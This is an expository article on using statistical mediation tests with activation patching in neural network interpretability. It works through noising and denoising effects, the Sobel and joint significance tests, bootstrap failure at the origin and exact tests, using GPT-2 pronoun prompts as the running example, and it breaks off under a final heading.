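# Testing whether a neural network component mediates a behaviour: what statistical mediation tests can and cannot contribute

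## What it means for a component to mediate a behaviour

Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for studying how a cause produces its effect through something in between. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin acts on the disease. Part of the drug's effect on the disease then occurs through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Psychologists and epidemiologists have used this idea for decades, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks adopted it around 2020. In their studies, the cause is a change in the network's input, the effect is a change in its output, and the candidate mediator is some internal part of the network.

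Interpretability researchers borrowed the definitions from mediation analysis but mostly left behind its significance tests. This is reasonable, because a medical researcher sees each patient either treated or untreated and has to infer the other outcome, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can run the same input twice, change one internal value the second time, and compare the results. Whether the tests are still useful for networks depends on what they test and how that relates to what the interventions measure.

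### One pronoun, one attention head, two scores

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word. Given the unfinished sentence "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", it might continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". The first continuation fits if *she* is the nurse, the second if *she* is the farmer. A model that has absorbed the usual gender stereotypes leans towards the first continuation after *she* and towards the second if *she* is replaced with *he*. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used sentences like this one to find out which parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, carry gender stereotypes from the input to the output.

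The two versions of the sentence form a prompt pair, a clean input x (with *she*) and a corrupted input x′ (with *he*), which differ only in the feature under study. To measure the behaviour, let Y be the log probability of "was caring" minus the log probability of "was screaming". Vig and colleagues used the ratio of the two probabilities, which becomes a difference when we take logarithms.

Inside the model, each word becomes a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each word, an attention head computes how much weight to give that word and each earlier one, then brings in information from them in those proportions. The activation of a part of the network is the numbers it produces on a given input. A component is any part whose activation researchers can read and replace: a neuron (one number per word), an attention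 head, the output of a whole layer, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the space of activations that researchers find with a separate training procedure.

Head 10 in layer 5 is one of the three heads that Vig and colleagues found most influential in the small model on these sentences. In their example, it attends from the pronoun to the occupation that the stereotype suggests. This pattern suggests that the head may mediate the behaviour, but a head can attend to "nurse" without the output depending on the information it takes from that word.

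Activation patching is the way to check. Run the model on x′ and store the head's activation. Then run it on x, and when the computation reaches that head, overwrite its activation with the stored one. Everything downstream of the head carries on as usual. If Y moves, the replacement moved it, because nothing else about the run has changed. (Vig and colleagues overwrote the head's attention weights. One can equally overwrite the vector that the head passes on to later layers, and the two operations need not give the same answer.)

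### Total, direct and indirect effects

M(x) is the component's activation when the network reads x, and Y(x, M(x′)) is the output score when the network reads x with the component's activation replaced by its activation from x′. An ordinary run on x gives Y(x, M(x)). Each prompt pair allows four runs. The values in the last column are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| The network reads | The component's activation comes from | Notation | Score |
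| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *she* | *she* | Y(x, M(x)) | 2.0 |
| *she* | *he* | Y(x, M(x′)) | 1.2 |
| *he* | *she* | Y(x′, M(x)) | −0.5 |
| *he* | *he* | Y(x′, M(x′)) | −1.0 |

The total effect is what changing the pronoun does when nobody interferes:

Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′)) = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0

The indirect effect is the part of this that passes through the component. There are two ways to measure it. Noising starts from the clean run and puts the corrupted activation in:

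Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) = 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8

Denoising starts from the corrupted run and puts the clean activation in:

Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′)) = −0.5 − (−1.0) = 0.5

The direct effect is the part of the prompt's effect that does not pass through the component. We measure it by changing the prompt while holding the component's activation fixed. It also has two versions, because the activation can be held at either its corrupted or its clean value. With the corrupted activation the direct effect is 1.2 − (−1.0) = 2.2, and with the clean activation it is 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5.

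The noising measurement and the direct effect at the corrupted activation add up to the total effect (0.8 + 2.2 = 3.0), as do the denoising measurement and the direct effect at the clean activation (0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0). Pairing either measurement with the other direct effect gives a sum that is off by 0.3. That gap equals the interaction, the noising measurement minus the denoising measurement. The interaction shows how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

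When a treatment and a mediator interact, the direct and indirect effects can both be zero even though the treatment works. In an example from *The Book of Why*, by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells, a drug activates a protein in the body, and the drug and protein then attack the disease together, each useless without the other. Activating the protein in an untreated patient does nothing, and neither does giving the drug while keeping the protein inactive. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero by these measurements, yet the drug works. In patching terms, with treatment as the clean input, denoising gives zero for the protein, while noising gives the whole effect. A report that a component "has no indirect effect" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether its author used denoising or noising.

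### Where the definitions come from

The counterfactual definitions are older than their use on networks, and their inventors thought the quantities they defined could hardly ever be observed. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which every subject receives both the exposure and its absence, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. When the exposure and the intermediate variable interact, randomising both does not separate the effects either.

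*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) then gave definitions that do not assume a linear model. In the aspirin example, the indirect effect for a patient is how much the outcome would change if the patient, still without the drug, took as much aspirin as he or she would have taken with it. Finding out that amount would require giving the patient the drug, and the patient could then no longer be observed untreated. Much of the paper therefore deals with the assumptions needed to estimate the average indirect effect from data in which no patient's indirect effect is observed.

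This difficulty does not arise with a neural network. As Vig and colleagues point out, a trained model can produce an output for the same sentence under any intervention, so Y(x, M(x′)), which is hypothetical in medicine, can be computed directly. They called their work a first attempt to adopt mediation analysis for interpreting language models. In the small GPT-2, they found that intervening on 10 selected attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, as expected when interactions are small, though later experiments found that interactions are not always small.

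The approach spread. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, published in *Computational Linguistics*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose mediation analysis as the common framework for interpretability research on language models. They classify studies by the kind of mediator and the method of searching for it. The survey's 2024 preprint uses the noising form of the indirect effect, which is the score in a normal run minus the score in a run on the same input with the mediator changed.

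The terminology is inconsistent. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the change in output when the input stays at a reference value and only the mediator changes. Whether this is noising or denoising depends on which prompt is the reference. Vig and colleagues use the original sentence, so their natural indirect effect is a noising measurement if that sentence is the clean one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) also uses the name for the effect of inserting a counterfactual activation into a reference run.

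*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) takes the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so Pearl's formula describes denoising. But the paper follows a different convention, which goes back to Robins and Greenland, and calls this the "pure indirect effect", using "natural indirect effect" for noising. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls both quantities "natural", one "pure natural" and the other "total natural". Because the names differ between papers, a reader can reliably tell which activation went into which run only by checking the formula.

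### The linear model, and why the indirect effect is a product

Psychologists took a different approach to mediation, using regression to find mediating variables. *Mediation Analysis* (MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz, 2007) defines a mediating variable as one that transmits the effect of an independent variable on a dependent variable. A 1986 paper by Reuben Baron and David Kenny made the method popular and had drawn nearly 125,000 citations by the count in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*. The counterfactual school came later and, according to *Mediation analysis with intermediate confounding* (De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues, 2014), gave the earlier concepts definitions that don't depend on any particular model.

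The regression version needs two equations. Let X be 1 for a clean prompt and 0 for a corrupted one, let M be a single number that the researcher records from the component, and let Y be the output score as before. Then

M = i + aX + error

Y = j + cX + bM + error

Here i and j are intercepts, a is the effect of the input on the component, b is the effect of the component on the output with the input held fixed, and c is the direct effect of the input on the output. The error terms represent everything else that makes values differ between prompts.

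In this model, the indirect effect is ab whether it is measured by noising or denoising. For a given sentence, moving X from 0 to 1 raises M by a, and by the second equation, Y rises by b for each unit of M. Noising holds the input at 1 and compares Y when the component has the value M(0) with Y when it has the value M(1), which gives a difference of ab. Denoising makes the same comparison with the input held at 0. The term cX is now 0 instead of c, but it is the same for both values of the component, so it cancels and the difference is again ab. The direct effect is c, and the total effect is c + ab.

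This is why researchers in the regression tradition estimate *a* by regressing M on X, estimate *b* by regressing Y on X and M together, and multiply the two. In a linear model with no missing data, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the same number, as *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* notes.

Denoising and noising give different results if the second equation includes a term dXM, which makes the component's effect on the output depend on the input. The equation is then Y = j + cX + bM + dXM + error. Denoising, with X at 0, still gives ab, but noising, with X at 1, gives a(b + d). The difference, ad, is the interaction. In the drug and protein example, b and c are both zero and the whole effect comes from d. The title of *The Correspondence Between Causal and Traditional Mediation Analysis* identifies this term as the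 link between the two schools. Without it, their estimates agree when the mediator and outcome are both continuous.

So the product ab deserves the name "indirect effect" only under assumptions, and every one of them is open to question in a network:

- The relations are linear. Doubling the change in the component's activation has to double the change in the output score, and networks contain many operations for which this fails.
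- There is no interaction, so d = 0, and noising and denoising agree.
- The mediator is a single number. A neuron at one word position satisfies this. An attention head produces a whole vector at every word, and someone has to decide how to boil it down before the equations apply.
- There is no confounding, which means that nothing left out of the equations drives two of the variables at once. The researcher chooses the pronoun, so X gives little trouble. M is another matter. Sentences differ in their verbs, occupations and length, and these differences can alter both the head's activation and, by other routes, the output. Earlier components also respond to the pronoun and feed both the head and the output. A regression of Y on M may credit the head with the work of its neighbours. Patching does not have this problem, because there the researcher sets the head's activation.
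- The errors are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. Independence has two parts here: the error in one equation must tell nothing about the error in the other, and one prompt's errors must tell nothing about another's. Sets of prompts that researchers build from templates strain the second part. For their experiments on neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 examples, and it would be surprising if 169 sentences with the same template behaved like 169 independent draws.

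The error terms describe variation between prompts. The word "error" is a little odd here because a network has almost no measurement noise, since the same input gives the same output.

### What a test adds to a measurement

For a single prompt pair, the four runs give the indirect effect exactly, so there is nothing to test. Uncertainty arises when someone generalises from a few hundred pairs to the behaviour as a whole, because another few hundred would have given a somewhat different average.

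In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models notice that "John and Mark smiled" implies that John smiled, while "John and Mark built a house" may not imply that John built one. Their dataset had 164 items with each kind of predicate. Because it was small, they ran a one-sample t-test on the average total effect to draw a conclusion about all the matched pairs they might have written.

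Such a test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the effect is zero, and measures how surprising the data would be if it were true. The researcher fixes a level α in advance, here 0.05, which is the highest rate at which the test should reject the null hypothesis when it is true. The actual rate is the test's type I error. Its power is the rate at which it rejects the null hypothesis when there is an effect, and this depends on the size of the effect and the number of prompts. A test whose type I error is below its level is conservative. If the level is 5% but the test falsely rejects only 1% of the time, its threshold is stricter than it needs to be, and it will miss real effects as a result.

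The conclusion also applies only to the population of prompts from which the sample was drawn. Vig and colleagues report most of their attention results on a filtered set, which excludes the examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. Filtering seems sensible for locating heads, but a significance test on the filtered set would apply only to sentences on which the model already shows the bias.

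Ban and colleagues tested the total effect. A component's indirect effect can be tested in two ways. A direct test patches every prompt pair, computes the indirect effect for each, and uses the same one-sample t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. A two-part test estimates a and b separately, divides each estimate by its standard error to get the statistics T_a and T_b, and combines these to test ab. Psychologists, who could not use patching, developed the two-part test, and no published study seems to have applied it to patching data. The null hypothesis of the two-part test is ab = 0, which is true if a, b or both are zero.

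## Mathematical results: why the standard tests reject too rarely

Draw a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, so that every possible component is a point. A component mediates the behaviour if its point lies off both axes. The null hypothesis ab = 0 is therefore the axes themselves, two lines that cross at the origin. Statisticians call it a composite null hypothesis because it can be true in different ways:

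- a = 0 and b ≠ 0 (the vertical axis without the origin). The pronoun does not affect the head, although changing the head's activation would change the output.
- a ≠ 0 and b = 0 (the horizontal axis without the origin). The head responds to the pronoun, but the output does not depend on the head.
- a = 0 and b = 0 (the origin). The head neither responds to the pronoun nor affects the output.

The standard tests perform worst when a and b are both at or near zero, as they are for many candidate mediators. In genome-wide studies, which test hundreds of thousands of DNA sites as possible mediators, both effects are zero for most sites, according to *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (He, Song and Xu, 2023). Neural networks may well be similar. Vig and colleagues matched the effect of intervening on all 144 heads by intervening on 10, which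 suggests that ab is close to zero for most of the others. Many of those heads probably respond little to the pronoun and have little influence on the choice of continuation.

### The Sobel test

Michael Sobel published the product-of-coefficients test in 1982. The test requires a standard error for the estimated product. Sobel derived one using the delta method, which approximates a curved function of the estimates with a straight line around the true values.

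Let â and b̂ be the estimates of a and b, with standard errors s_a and s_b, and let e_a and e_b be the estimation errors, so that â = a + e_a and b̂ = b + e_b. Multiplying out gives

âb̂ − ab = b·e_a + a·e_b + e_a·e_b

With n prompts, the errors e_a and e_b are of the order of 1/√n. Their product is of the order of 1/n, which is much smaller when n is large, so the delta method drops it. In the linear model the two errors are independent, and the variance of what remains is b²s_a² + a²s_b². Nobody knows a and b, so Sobel's formula uses the estimates in their place. The test statistic is the estimated product divided by the resulting standard error:

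S = âb̂ / √(b̂²s_a² + â²s_b²)

Dividing the top and bottom by s_a·s_b leaves only the two t-statistics:

S = T_a·T_b / √(T_a² + T_b²)

The Sobel test treats S as a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. At the 5% level it rejects the null hypothesis if S is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

This works well if exactly one of the two effects is zero and there are many prompts. Suppose a = 0 and b ≠ 0. As the number of prompts grows, the absolute value of T_b grows without limit, while T_a still fluctuates around zero. The square root is then almost equal to the absolute value of T_b, which cancels the T_b in the numerator, so S is close to T_a, with the sign reversed if T_b is negative. T_a has a standard normal distribution when a = 0, so S approximately has one too. The same argument works with a and b exchanged.

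### What happens at the origin

If a = b = 0, the two terms that the delta method keeps, b·e_a and a·e_b, are both exactly zero. The only nonzero term is e_a·e_b, which the method drops. The gradient of the product ab is (b, a), which is (0, 0) at the origin, so the linear approximation is flat there and can't describe how the estimated product varies.

The statistic S still has a definite distribution there, and Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subsampling-based Tests in Mediation Analysis*, give a short derivation of it. At the origin, with a large sample, T_a and T_b are independent standard normal variables. Plot them as a point and describe the point by its distance R from the centre and its angle θ:

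T_a = R cos θ and T_b = R sin θ

The square root in the formula for S is then simply R, so

S = R cos θ sin θ = ½ R sin 2θ

The joint distribution of two independent standard normal variables is the same in every direction, so θ is equally likely to be any angle on the circle, and so is 2θ. R sin 2θ therefore has the same distribution as R sin θ, which is T_b, a standard normal variable. S is half of a standard normal variable, so its variance is 1/4 instead of 1.

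Half of a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 in absolute value only when the full variable exceeds 3.92 in absolute value. This happens with probability 0.00009, or about once in 11,000 tests, whereas the 5% level allows one false rejection in 20.

The result is older than its use in mediation analysis. Glonek (1993), in *On the Behavior of Wald Statistics*, studied the hypothesis that at least one of two interactions in a contingency table is absent, which has the same crossed-lines shape. The Sobel test is a Wald test, meaning that it divides an estimate by its standard error, and Glonek described how such tests behave where the lines cross. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing for Causal Mediation Effects*, used the limit to explain why the Sobel test has so little power in genome-wide studies. Simulations had shown the low power since the late 1990s but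 had not explained it.

Assuming independence shortens the derivation, but Glonek's theorem does not require it. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (Drton and Xiao, 2013) states that the statistic's variance at the origin is 1/4 however the two estimates are correlated, provided that the standard error includes a term for their covariance. Sobel's usual formula omits this term. If T_a and T_b are always equal, the complete formula gives a statistic half the size of T_a, consistent with the theorem, while the usual formula gives one √2 times as large as that.

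Drton and Xiao also consider products of more than two coefficients. For k independent estimates whose true values are all zero, the variance of the statistic is 1/k². A longer path, such as one from the pronoun to one head, then to a second head and on to the output, has three coefficients. If all three are zero, the Sobel-type test at the 5% level would reject about four times in a billion.

### The joint significance test

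The joint significance test uses separate tests of a = 0 and b = 0, each at the 5% level, instead of a test of their product. The result counts as mediation only if both tests reject. The p-value is the larger of the two, so some statisticians call this the MaxP test.

*Improving Efficiency of Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses* (Leibovici and Goldberg, 2021) describes the joint test as an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is the union of two simpler ones, a = 0 or b = 0, and the test rejects in the intersection of their rejection regions, where the evidence is against both. If the null hypothesis is true, at least one of the effects is zero. Suppose it is a. The joint test rejects only if the separate test of a rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. This bound does not depend on b or on how T_a and T_b are related, so the joint test is valid however the two estimates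 are correlated, as long as each separate test is valid.

The same reasoning shows where the joint test is conservative. If the estimates are independent, the probability of rejecting both hypotheses is the product of their separate rejection probabilities. At the origin, where a = b = 0, this is α × α = α², or 0.0025 at the 5% level. If a = 0 and b is large, the test of b rejects almost every time, so the joint test has a type I error rate close to 5%. Correlation between the estimates can only raise the rate at the origin, up to 5% if T_a and T_b always have the same absolute value.

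Liu and colleagues show that the joint significance test is also the likelihood ratio test for ab = 0. A likelihood ratio test compares the best fit to the data under the null hypothesis with the best fit without that restriction. On a graph of T_a against T_b, this amounts to measuring the distance from the observed point to the nearest axis, and the test rejects if that distance is more than 1.96. When the true point is far out along one axis, the other axis is too distant to matter, and 1.96 is the right threshold. When the true point is near the origin, the observed point must land more than 1.96 from both axes, which rarely happens by chance.

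### The Sobel test rejects only where the joint test does

The Sobel test is the more conservative of the two everywhere. Squaring S and turning the fraction upside down gives

1/S² = 1/T_a² + 1/T_b²

The left side is larger than either term on the right, so |S| is smaller than both |T_a| and |T_b|. If |S| exceeds 1.96, so do |T_a| and |T_b|, and the joint test rejects.

The converse fails. Suppose a researcher finds T_a = 2.5 and T_b = 2.2. Then

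S = (2.5 × 2.2) / √(6.25 + 4.84) = 5.5 / 3.33 = 1.65

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. The separate p-values are 0.012 for a and 0.028 for b, so the joint test gives 0.028. With the same data and the same level, one test finds mediation and the other does not. When T_a and T_b are equal, both must reach 2.77 before the Sobel test rejects, while 1.96 is enough for the joint test.

Huang (2019) proved in *Genome-wide analyses of sparse mediation effects under composite null hypotheses* that the joint test always gives a smaller p-value than the Sobel test. Since the joint test also keeps its false positive rate at or below the chosen level, there is little reason to use the Sobel test to decide whether mediation exists, even though standard statistical packages still offer it.

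### The cost in power

The probability of rejection changes smoothly with a and b, so a test that rarely rejects at the origin will also rarely reject near it, even where both effects are nonzero.

When the estimates are independent, the power of the joint test is the product of the powers of the two separate tests. The expected value of T_a is approximately a divided by the standard error of its estimate, and likewise for b. If both expected values are 1, each separate test rejects 17% of the time and the joint test rejects 2.9% of the time. Declaring mediation at random in 5% of cases, without using the data, would detect more true mediators of this kind with the same guarantee against false rejections. *Improved Tests for Mediation* (2024) points out that the standard test's power can be almost equal to its type I error, so the test can hardly tell a mediator from a non-mediator.

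Power also depends on how the indirect effect divides between a and b. Liu and colleagues find that, for an indirect effect of a given strength, both tests have the most power when the two links are equally strong relative to their standard errors. The joint test has 27% power when the test statistics for the two links have expected values of 2 and 2, but only 17% when they are 1 and 4, because it requires both links to be significant and the weaker one rarely is. Mediation by a head that reacts strongly to the pronoun but only slightly affects the output is therefore hard to detect, however precisely the researcher has measured the head's reaction.

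Using the correct distribution for the origin would give both tests a type I error of exactly 5% there, but they would reject far too often elsewhere on the axes. The Sobel test would reject beyond 0.98 instead of 1.96, and the joint test would require each T to be beyond 1.217, which corresponds to a separate p-value below √0.05, or about 0.22. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen (2020), in *A Nearly Similar Powerful Test for Mediation*, put the worst-case error of the recalibrated tests at more than 30% for the Sobel test and more than 20% for the joint test. The standard and recalibrated cutoffs are each right for a different part of the null hypothesis, and the researcher does not know which part applies. Later work recovers much of the lost power by changing the shape of the rejection region instead.

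### Why more data does not remove the problem

When a = 0 and b is not zero, the Sobel statistic approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of prompts grows, so its type I error approaches 5%. Liu and colleagues illustrated this by drawing random values of the statistic for sample sizes of 100, 500 and 5,000. With a = 0 and b = 0.2, the distribution moved towards the standard normal as the sample grew. When both effects were zero, its variance stayed at 0.25.

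The number of prompts needed depends on b. If a component has a = 0 and 100 prompts give an expected T_b of 1, it takes 400 prompts to reach 2 and 900 to reach 3, because the expected T_b grows with the square root of the number of prompts. The table shows how often each test falsely rejects at the 5% level, calculated from the formulas above for independent estimates.

| Prompts | Expected T_b | Sobel test | Joint significance test |
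| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0085 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.0036 | 0.026 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.050 |

With 2,500 prompts, the joint test's error rate has reached its nominal level for this component, while the Sobel test's is still below it. A component whose b is a fifth as large has an expected T_b of only 1 with the same number of prompts, so its error rates are those in the top row. It would need 62,500 prompts to reach the bottom row, and with that many prompts a component with a still smaller b would be in the top row.

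Mathematicians call this non-uniform convergence. For each fixed non-zero b, the error rate converges to 5%. But the number of prompts needed grows without limit as b approaches zero, so no sample size is large enough for every b. Miles and Chambaz (2021) point out in *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis* that at any given sample size, the normal approximation is poor in a region around the origin. The region's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but never reaches zero. Estimation errors shrink at the same rate, so the data cannot reliably show whether a component is inside the region.

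This problem arises when a test reduces the pair of estimates (T_a, T_b) to one number, such as their product or the smaller of their absolute values, and compares that number with a single reference distribution. The pair itself does not have this problem. Miles and Chambaz assume that it converges uniformly to a two-dimensional normal distribution, as it does in the usual linear models.

How much this matters for networks depends on what the researcher is looking for. Because prompts are easier to obtain than patients, a researcher who decides in advance to ignore effects below a certain size can, in principle, run enough prompts that neither test rejects too rarely for larger effects. This is harder if the prompts come from a few templates and so are not independent. Running more prompts also doesn't help in a search through many components, most of which have small effects.

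### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail too

Researchers usually use the bootstrap when a formula for the standard error is unreliable. They draw n prompts at random from the n in the dataset, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They then estimate a and b again from this sample and multiply them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the products form an interval, and the test rejects ab = 0 if the interval excludes zero. The method doesn't assume that the products are normally distributed, but that alone doesn't guarantee that it avoids the problem at the origin.

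He and colleagues show algebraically why it is not. At the origin the estimates consist entirely of error. Write them as â = z_a/√n and b̂ = z_b/√n, where z_a and z_b are random numbers whose spread does not depend on n. The error in the estimated product, multiplied by n, is

z_a·z_b

A bootstrap sample adds fresh errors z_a′ and z_b′ to estimates that already contain the original ones. The difference between the bootstrap product and the original product, again multiplied by n, is

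z_a·z_b′ + z_a′·z_b + z_a′·z_b′

The bootstrap is supposed to reproduce the distribution of the error in the estimated product, but only the term z_a′·z_b′ does so here. The other two terms are surplus, and they arise because the resampling is centred on (â, b̂) instead of the origin. If the z's are independent with variance 1, the true error has variance 1, while the bootstrap version has variance 1 + z_a² + z_b², which averages 3. The surplus terms keep their relative size in larger samples, because (â, b̂) approaches the origin at the same rate as the resampling errors shrink.

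This is a special case of a general theorem. *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy* (2019) proves that the standard bootstrap is inconsistent whenever the first derivative of the quantity of interest is zero and the second is not, as with ab when a and b are both zero.

The sources differ on whether the bootstrap rejects too rarely or too often. He and colleagues describe it as overly conservative when both effects are zero, which fits with a variance that is too large. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen call bootstrap tests oversized, meaning they reject too often. Both can be right, because a test's size is its highest rejection rate anywhere on the null hypothesis. A test can reject too rarely at the origin, where both effects are zero, and too often elsewhere on the axes.

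As an alternative, Drton and Xiao mention drawing fewer than n prompts for each bootstrap sample. Resampling errors are larger in smaller samples, and if the samples are small enough, the distance between (â, b̂) and the origin becomes negligible by comparison.

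## Mathematical results: tests that recover the lost power

On a graph of T_a against T_b, the joint significance test rejects in the four corners, where both statistics are more than 1.96 from zero. If a = b = 0, this happens only 0.25% of the time, so a test at the 5% level could also reject in other regions with a total probability of 4.75%. The added regions must not push the error rate above 5% when one of a and b is zero and the other is far from zero, where the joint test is already close to that limit.

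### Matching bands

Miles and Chambaz found rejection regions that make the error rate exactly 5% everywhere on the null hypothesis. They cut the standard normal distribution into 2/α intervals of equal probability. At the 5% level this gives 40 intervals, each with probability 0.025. The outermost two lie above 1.96 and below −1.96, the next two run from 1.645 to 1.96 and from −1.96 to −1.645, and the innermost two cover the values within 0.063 of zero. Making the same cuts on both axes of the graph divides it into 1,600 cells. The test rejects if T_a and T_b fall in the same interval or in mirror-image intervals, which correspond to the 80 cells along the two diagonals.

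The new test divides the range of p-values from 0 to 1 into 20 bands (0 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10, and so on) and rejects if the separate p-values for a and b fall in the same band. The joint test rejects only if both are in the lowest band, so the new test rejects whenever the joint test does.

To see why the error rate is exactly 5%, suppose that b = 0 and a has any value. T_b is then a standard normal variable, so whichever band T_a falls in, T_b has a 5% chance of falling in the same one. The test therefore falsely rejects 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies if a = 0 and b has any value. The error rate doesn't depend on the size of the nonzero effect, which determines how conservative the Sobel and joint tests are. The argument does require T_a and T_b to be independent, because otherwise the chance of a match would no longer be 5%.

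The new test is similar, meaning that its type I error rate equals its level at every point of the null hypothesis. It is also minimax, meaning that its worst-case power is as high as possible. A component with tiny nonzero a and b is almost indistinguishable from one where both are zero, so no test at the 5% level can have worst-case power above 5%. The new test reaches that limit, whereas the joint test's worst-case power is 0.25%.

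The gain in power is small. If T_a and T_b both have an expected value of 1, the matching rule gives a power of about 7%, compared with 2.9% for the joint test. If both expected values are 2, the power rises from 27% to 29%. The matching rule still misses most mediators that are too weak for the joint test to detect.

The method also works when the component's effect differs between the two prompts. With this interaction, the noising effect in the linear model is a(b + d), which is still a product of two quantities. As Miles and Chambaz point out, a researcher can test it in the same way, using the estimate of b + d and its standard error instead of those for b.

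Van Garderen and van Giersbergen prove that an exact test with a boundary of this kind exists only if 1/α is a whole number, as it is at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels. An earlier version of their paper proved that no exact test exists if the boundary must rise steadily. Miles and Chambaz avoided this problem by letting the boundary rise in steps. For other levels, they give a slightly conservative version, whose error rate is at most 0.0006 below the chosen level when that level is under 5%.

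### Why an exact test must reject close to the null

If T_a and T_b are both 0.05, both p-values are 0.96, yet the matching rule leads us to conclude that there is mediation. Miles and Chambaz prove that every similar test has a problem of this kind, because it must reject for some pairs (T_a, T_b) arbitrarily close to one of the axes.

To see why, let b = 0 again, and let h(t) be the probability that the test rejects when T_a = t. For a similar test, the average of h(T_a) must be 5% for every value of a. Changing a shifts the distribution of T_a without changing its shape. For normal distributions, the average can stay at 5% under every shift only if h(t) is 5% at almost every t (a property called completeness). So even when T_a is very close to zero, and there is no evidence that the prompt affects the component, the test must still reject for some values of T_b, with a total probability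 of 5%.

### Nearly exact tests

Van Garderen and van Giersbergen avoid the worst of these rejections by allowing the error rate to fall slightly below 5%. Their test compares the smaller of |T_a| and |T_b| with a cutoff that depends on the larger. They start with a flexible curve for this cutoff, compute the error rate at many points on the null hypothesis, and adjust the curve until the rate is almost constant, with a minimum of 4.999%. They also choose the curve so that the test's power is close to the highest that any nearly similar test could achieve. The paper prints the cutoffs in a table, so researchers do not have to repeat the computation.

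If the larger statistic is above about 2.1, the test rejects when the smaller one exceeds 1.96, as in the joint test. Below that, the test rejects only if the two statistics are nearly equal. They must be within about 0.13 of each other if the larger is 2, and within about 0.04 if it is 1. The test never rejects if the larger is below 0.1.

The table below applies the three tests to some invented pairs at the 5% level.

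| \|T_a\| and \|T_b\| | Joint significance | Matching bands | Nearly similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 and 0.04 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 0.50 and 0.48 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1.90 and 1.70 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 2.50 and 1.70 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 2.05 and 1.94 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 2.50 and 2.20 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The nearly similar test does not reject when both test statistics are zero, but it does reject when they are 0.50 and 0.48, where both p-values are above 0.6.

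Miles and Chambaz also designed a test to perform well on average instead of in the worst case. It requires a prior distribution, which specifies how likely different values of a and b are, and a loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of mistake is. They divide the central part of the graph into a fine grid and compute which cells to reject in to minimise the expected loss while keeping the error rate at 5% or below. Outside the grid, the test is the same as the joint test. If all mistakes count equally, the rejection region gains four separate patches, none of them within 0.1 of an axis. If missing a large effect counts as worse than missing a small one, it gains a single patch centred on the origin. Each significance level requires a new computation.

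*Improved Tests for Mediation* adds a simple extra rejection region to the joint test, which makes the error rate nearly constant and keeps the test easy to apply.

### The price of more power

The matching rule rejects for test statistics of 1.90 and 1.70 but accepts for 2.50 and 1.70, although the evidence for one link is stronger and the evidence for the other is unchanged. A test is information coherent if stronger evidence never turns a rejection into an acceptance. Van Garderen and Van Giersbergen (2022) proved in *On the Optimality of the LR Test for Mediation* that the joint significance test is the most powerful coherent test. Their theorem covers tests that treat the two statistics alike and ignore their signs. It also requires a test that rejects at one significance level to reject at every higher level.

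Coherence rules out any improvement on the joint test. Suppose a coherent test rejects for some pair in which |T_b| is 1.8. It must then also reject whenever |T_a| is at least as large as in that pair and |T_b| is at least 1.8. If b = 0 and a is very large, |T_a| will almost certainly be large enough, and |T_b| exceeds 1.8 about 7% of the time, so the error rate is above 5%. The same argument applies to any value below 1.96, so a coherent test at the 5% level can reject only where the joint test does.

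The matching rule can also reject at one level and accept at a higher one. Suppose a researcher tests two components and divides the 5% level equally between them, which is the standard Bonferroni correction. The bands are then 0.025 wide. If one component has p-values of 0.024 and 0.026, they fall in different bands, so the test accepts. If the researcher adds a third component, the bands shrink to 0.0167 and both p-values fall in the second one. The test now rejects for the same component, even though the correction was supposed to make it stricter.

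### Is it perverse to reject on two tiny statistics?

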